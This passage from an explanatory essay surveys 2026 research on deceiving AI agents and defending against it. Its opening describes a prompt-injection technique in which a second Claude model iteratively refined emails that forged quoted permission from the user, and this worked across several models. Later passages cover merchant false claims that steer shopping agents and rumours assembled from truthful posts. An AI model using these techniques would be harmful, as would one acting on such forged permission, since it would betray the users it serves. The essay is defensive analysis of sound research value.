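This happened in one scenario in 150 (0.67 per cent) when ordinary emails claimed the assistant already had permission. The researchers then had a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the emails and improve them using feedback from each failure. With three separate runs of up to 15 attempts per scenario, it succeeded in 96.7 per cent of scenarios. The first email was enough in 61.4 per cent of cases.

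The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the email, as if from an ongoing thread. In one example, the assistant identified the original email as a prompt injection. But when the attacker moved the permission in that email into a forged quotation, the assistant said the user had explicitly stated it.

The best emails also worked on other models without further changes. They succeeded 63.3 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4, 89.3 per cent on GPT-5.2 and 92.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates may not apply to current assistants.

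The assistant was easier to deceive under these conditions because its instructions were to judge for itself when a reply was appropriate and to send it without asking the user. The harm was also limited, because any reply counted as a success, even one that only confirmed a meeting.

This deception would be easier to expose than a false delivery record. Software could check the user's sent folder before accepting a quotation as genuine, because a message the user never sent won't be there. The company has no similar way to check whether paper has arrived, because its delivery records are themselves in doubt. A policy based on the user's actual request could also have withheld the email tool from an assistant whose only job was to write a summary.

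### What makes a second look independent?

Agents do not reliably notice false information on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of where errors enter long tasks, cites an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91 per cent of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59 per cent. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that agents adopted corrupted answers from a search tool 68.0 per cent of the time, and 56.4 per cent of the time even on questions they could answer correctly without the tool.

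Asking the same model again adds little if it reads the same evidence. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about company filings. For each of 60 questions, they changed one figure in the passage given to a small model, Mistral-7B, and sampled five answers. With the correct passage, the answers agreed 55 per cent of the time, and the most common answer was right for half the questions. With the false figure, the answers all came from the same wrong number, so they still agreed 59 per cent of the time, but the most common answer was never right.

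The researchers then compared two automatic checks. Checking against the passage that the model had read caught 35 per cent of the errors caused by the false figures, while checking against the original filing caught 77 per cent. With DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, the rates were 68 and 90 per cent on 40 questions. The 77 and 90 per cent rates are upper limits, because the researchers gave the check the exact, uncorrupted passage it needed. A real system would first have to find that passage, and a capable attacker might have altered the original too.

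A second model can catch mistakes that the first one misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 documents, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, containing 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the documents found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different model raised the figure to 56.7 per cent. However, this mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the improvement may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than a more independent one.

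A careful reader could find Song's planted errors by reading the work itself, but a forged delivery record may contain no visible error. In that case, another model couldn't detect the forgery by reading the record, however differently it was trained.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that several agents can agree on something their evidence doesn't establish. The researchers arranged truthful fragments into social media posts that hinted at an unproven rumour. For example, posts about the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* placed a police officer at the scene early on and later reported his death. An agent concluded that he was the first victim, which the posts didn't establish.

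Across 1,090 rumours, 12 of the 14 models accepted the claim in more than 65 per cent of runs. Acceptance stayed above 50 per cent when five agents voted, or when another model reviewed their reports together with the posts. A test like those in PIPES might find nothing wrong with any single post. Hu and colleagues had more success with a monitor that checks whether any individual post directly supports the claim. Telling agents the result raised the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

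Separate documents can also repeat a single source. Suppose the warehouse database, the daily stock report and a manager's email all list the paper as delivered. If the report and the email both took this from the database, the agent has one piece of evidence in three places. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) therefore proposes tracing each claim back to its original sources. Two claims u and v are independent only if both have sources that the system recognises and they share none of them:

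Roots(u) ∩ Roots(v) = ∅

*LaunderBench* (2026), a test of how research agents use sources, distinguishes testimony from hearsay. An employee who counted the boxes gives testimony, while a manager who heard about the count passes on hearsay. Citation laundering is the mistake of treating a chain of repeated reports as several first-hand accounts. Independent accounts are not sufficient for verification, though, because two people who have never spoken to each other can both be unreliable.

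An agent can invalidate its own check by searching for what it already believes. Beránek (2026) calls this apparent verification in *Constraining the Commit Boundary*, a paper about agents that decide whether two records refer to the same person or company. Suppose an invoice comes from "Northway Paper", and the agent wrongly assumes that this is the approved supplier Northway Paper Products. It searches for the approved supplier and finds a website, an address and several good reviews. These results are accurate and seem to confirm that the invoice is genuine. But the agent based its search on the mistaken assumption, and none of the results shows who sent the invoice.

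Beránek would let the agent use such material to plan its next steps, but not to authorise a permanent change such as merging the two companies' records. A merge would require evidence for the specific claim that they are the same company. Items that share a query, assumption or source would not count as independent support. Comparing the invoice's bank account number with the one the company already has on file would be a better test, because the result could prove the agent wrong.

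This is a sensible rule, but Beránek has not built or tested the system. It also depends on a record of where each item came from, so it can't detect a connection that nobody recorded.

### What a signature can establish

A digital signature proves who wrote a message. If the assistant in the email experiment had accepted only instructions signed by the user, the forged quotations would have failed. A signature does not protect against a signer who is lying or mistaken.

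Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, demonstrate this with AP2, a payment protocol that binds a user's permission to a particular purchase. In one of their attacks, a merchant adds a false claim to a product description, for instance that the cheaper of two suitable products has been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. A shopping agent using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then recommended the more expensive product in 73.3 per cent of trials. Every signature in the resulting purchase was valid, because the signatures covered the product, price and parties, which were all correct, but not the agent's reason for choosing the product.

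The attack contained no command for a filter to remove. PIPES might not have helped either, because a merchant is a proper source of information about its own stock. The attack's success varied greatly between models. It worked to some extent on all 17 versions of Google's models that the researchers tested, but only 1.2 per cent of the time on one model from another company.

Louck and colleagues' defence blocks attacks that leave a mismatch in the data, such as a price that differs from the one displayed. A false claim that steers the agent's choice, such as that the merchant has discontinued a cheaper product, leaves no mismatch. At most, the defence requires the user to confirm the purchase when the agent picks the more expensive of two matching products. It skips this step if the purchase is within a budget the user has set. In either case, it can't determine whether the merchant has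 really discontinued the cheaper product.

### What a separate source can add

An independent source can contradict a false report, even a signed one. If the courier photographs every delivery and a warehouse employee counts the boxes, a forger has to falsify both the photograph and the count. As with redundant sensors, a disagreement between the two gives the agent at least a reason to withhold the payment.

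Keeping the sources separate is difficult. If the courier's photographs and the warehouse's counts go into the same database, an intruder who controls the database can change both. If the warehouse employee signs the courier's delivery note without looking in the boxes, the signature adds no independent evidence. Separate sources also require money and time, so it makes sense to reserve them for payments large enough to justify a count.

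For some facts, the agent has no separate source. Only the restaurant's cooks know how much chilli went into the noodles, at least until the customer tastes them.

### Asking a person

Designers often have an agent ask the user when it is unsure. This works only if the user knows something the agent doesn't, or is willing to find out. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate from a pile of CVs, with the help of compromised agents. Only 8.6 per cent noticed the attacks. The effective warnings interrupted people's work and were easy to verify.

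More information helps people judge a proposed action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user had allowed an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor an innocent-looking file that it had built earlier from the raw invoices.

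People approved 55.0 per cent of the forbidden actions when they saw a conventional approval prompt. They approved 32.5 per cent when the prompt also showed the exact command, the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's steps, and 24.2 per cent when it organised the same facts into a short statement of the consequences, linked to the steps behind it. The difference between the log and the statement could easily have arisen by chance. People also took longer to decide with the statement than with the conventional prompt, typically 33 seconds instead of 16, and approved slightly fewer legitimate actions, 85.8 per cent compared with 91.7.

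Those volunteers had an accurate record of what the agent had done. A complete log of the paper purchase would record that the agent had read "delivered" in the warehouse database, and a person who read the log carefully would have good reason to approve the payment.

People can also work hard to check an agent's work without producing the evidence they need. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied considerably.

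Frequent approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval. Without it, a session could involve hundreds of prompts.

The request should therefore be rare and ask for a fact the person can observe. A finance manager asked "Approve $420 for paper?" will probably look at the same database as the agent, while a warehouse employee asked "How many boxes of paper are on shelf 12?" has to go and look. The question should leave out the number on the invoice so that the employee can't repeat it.
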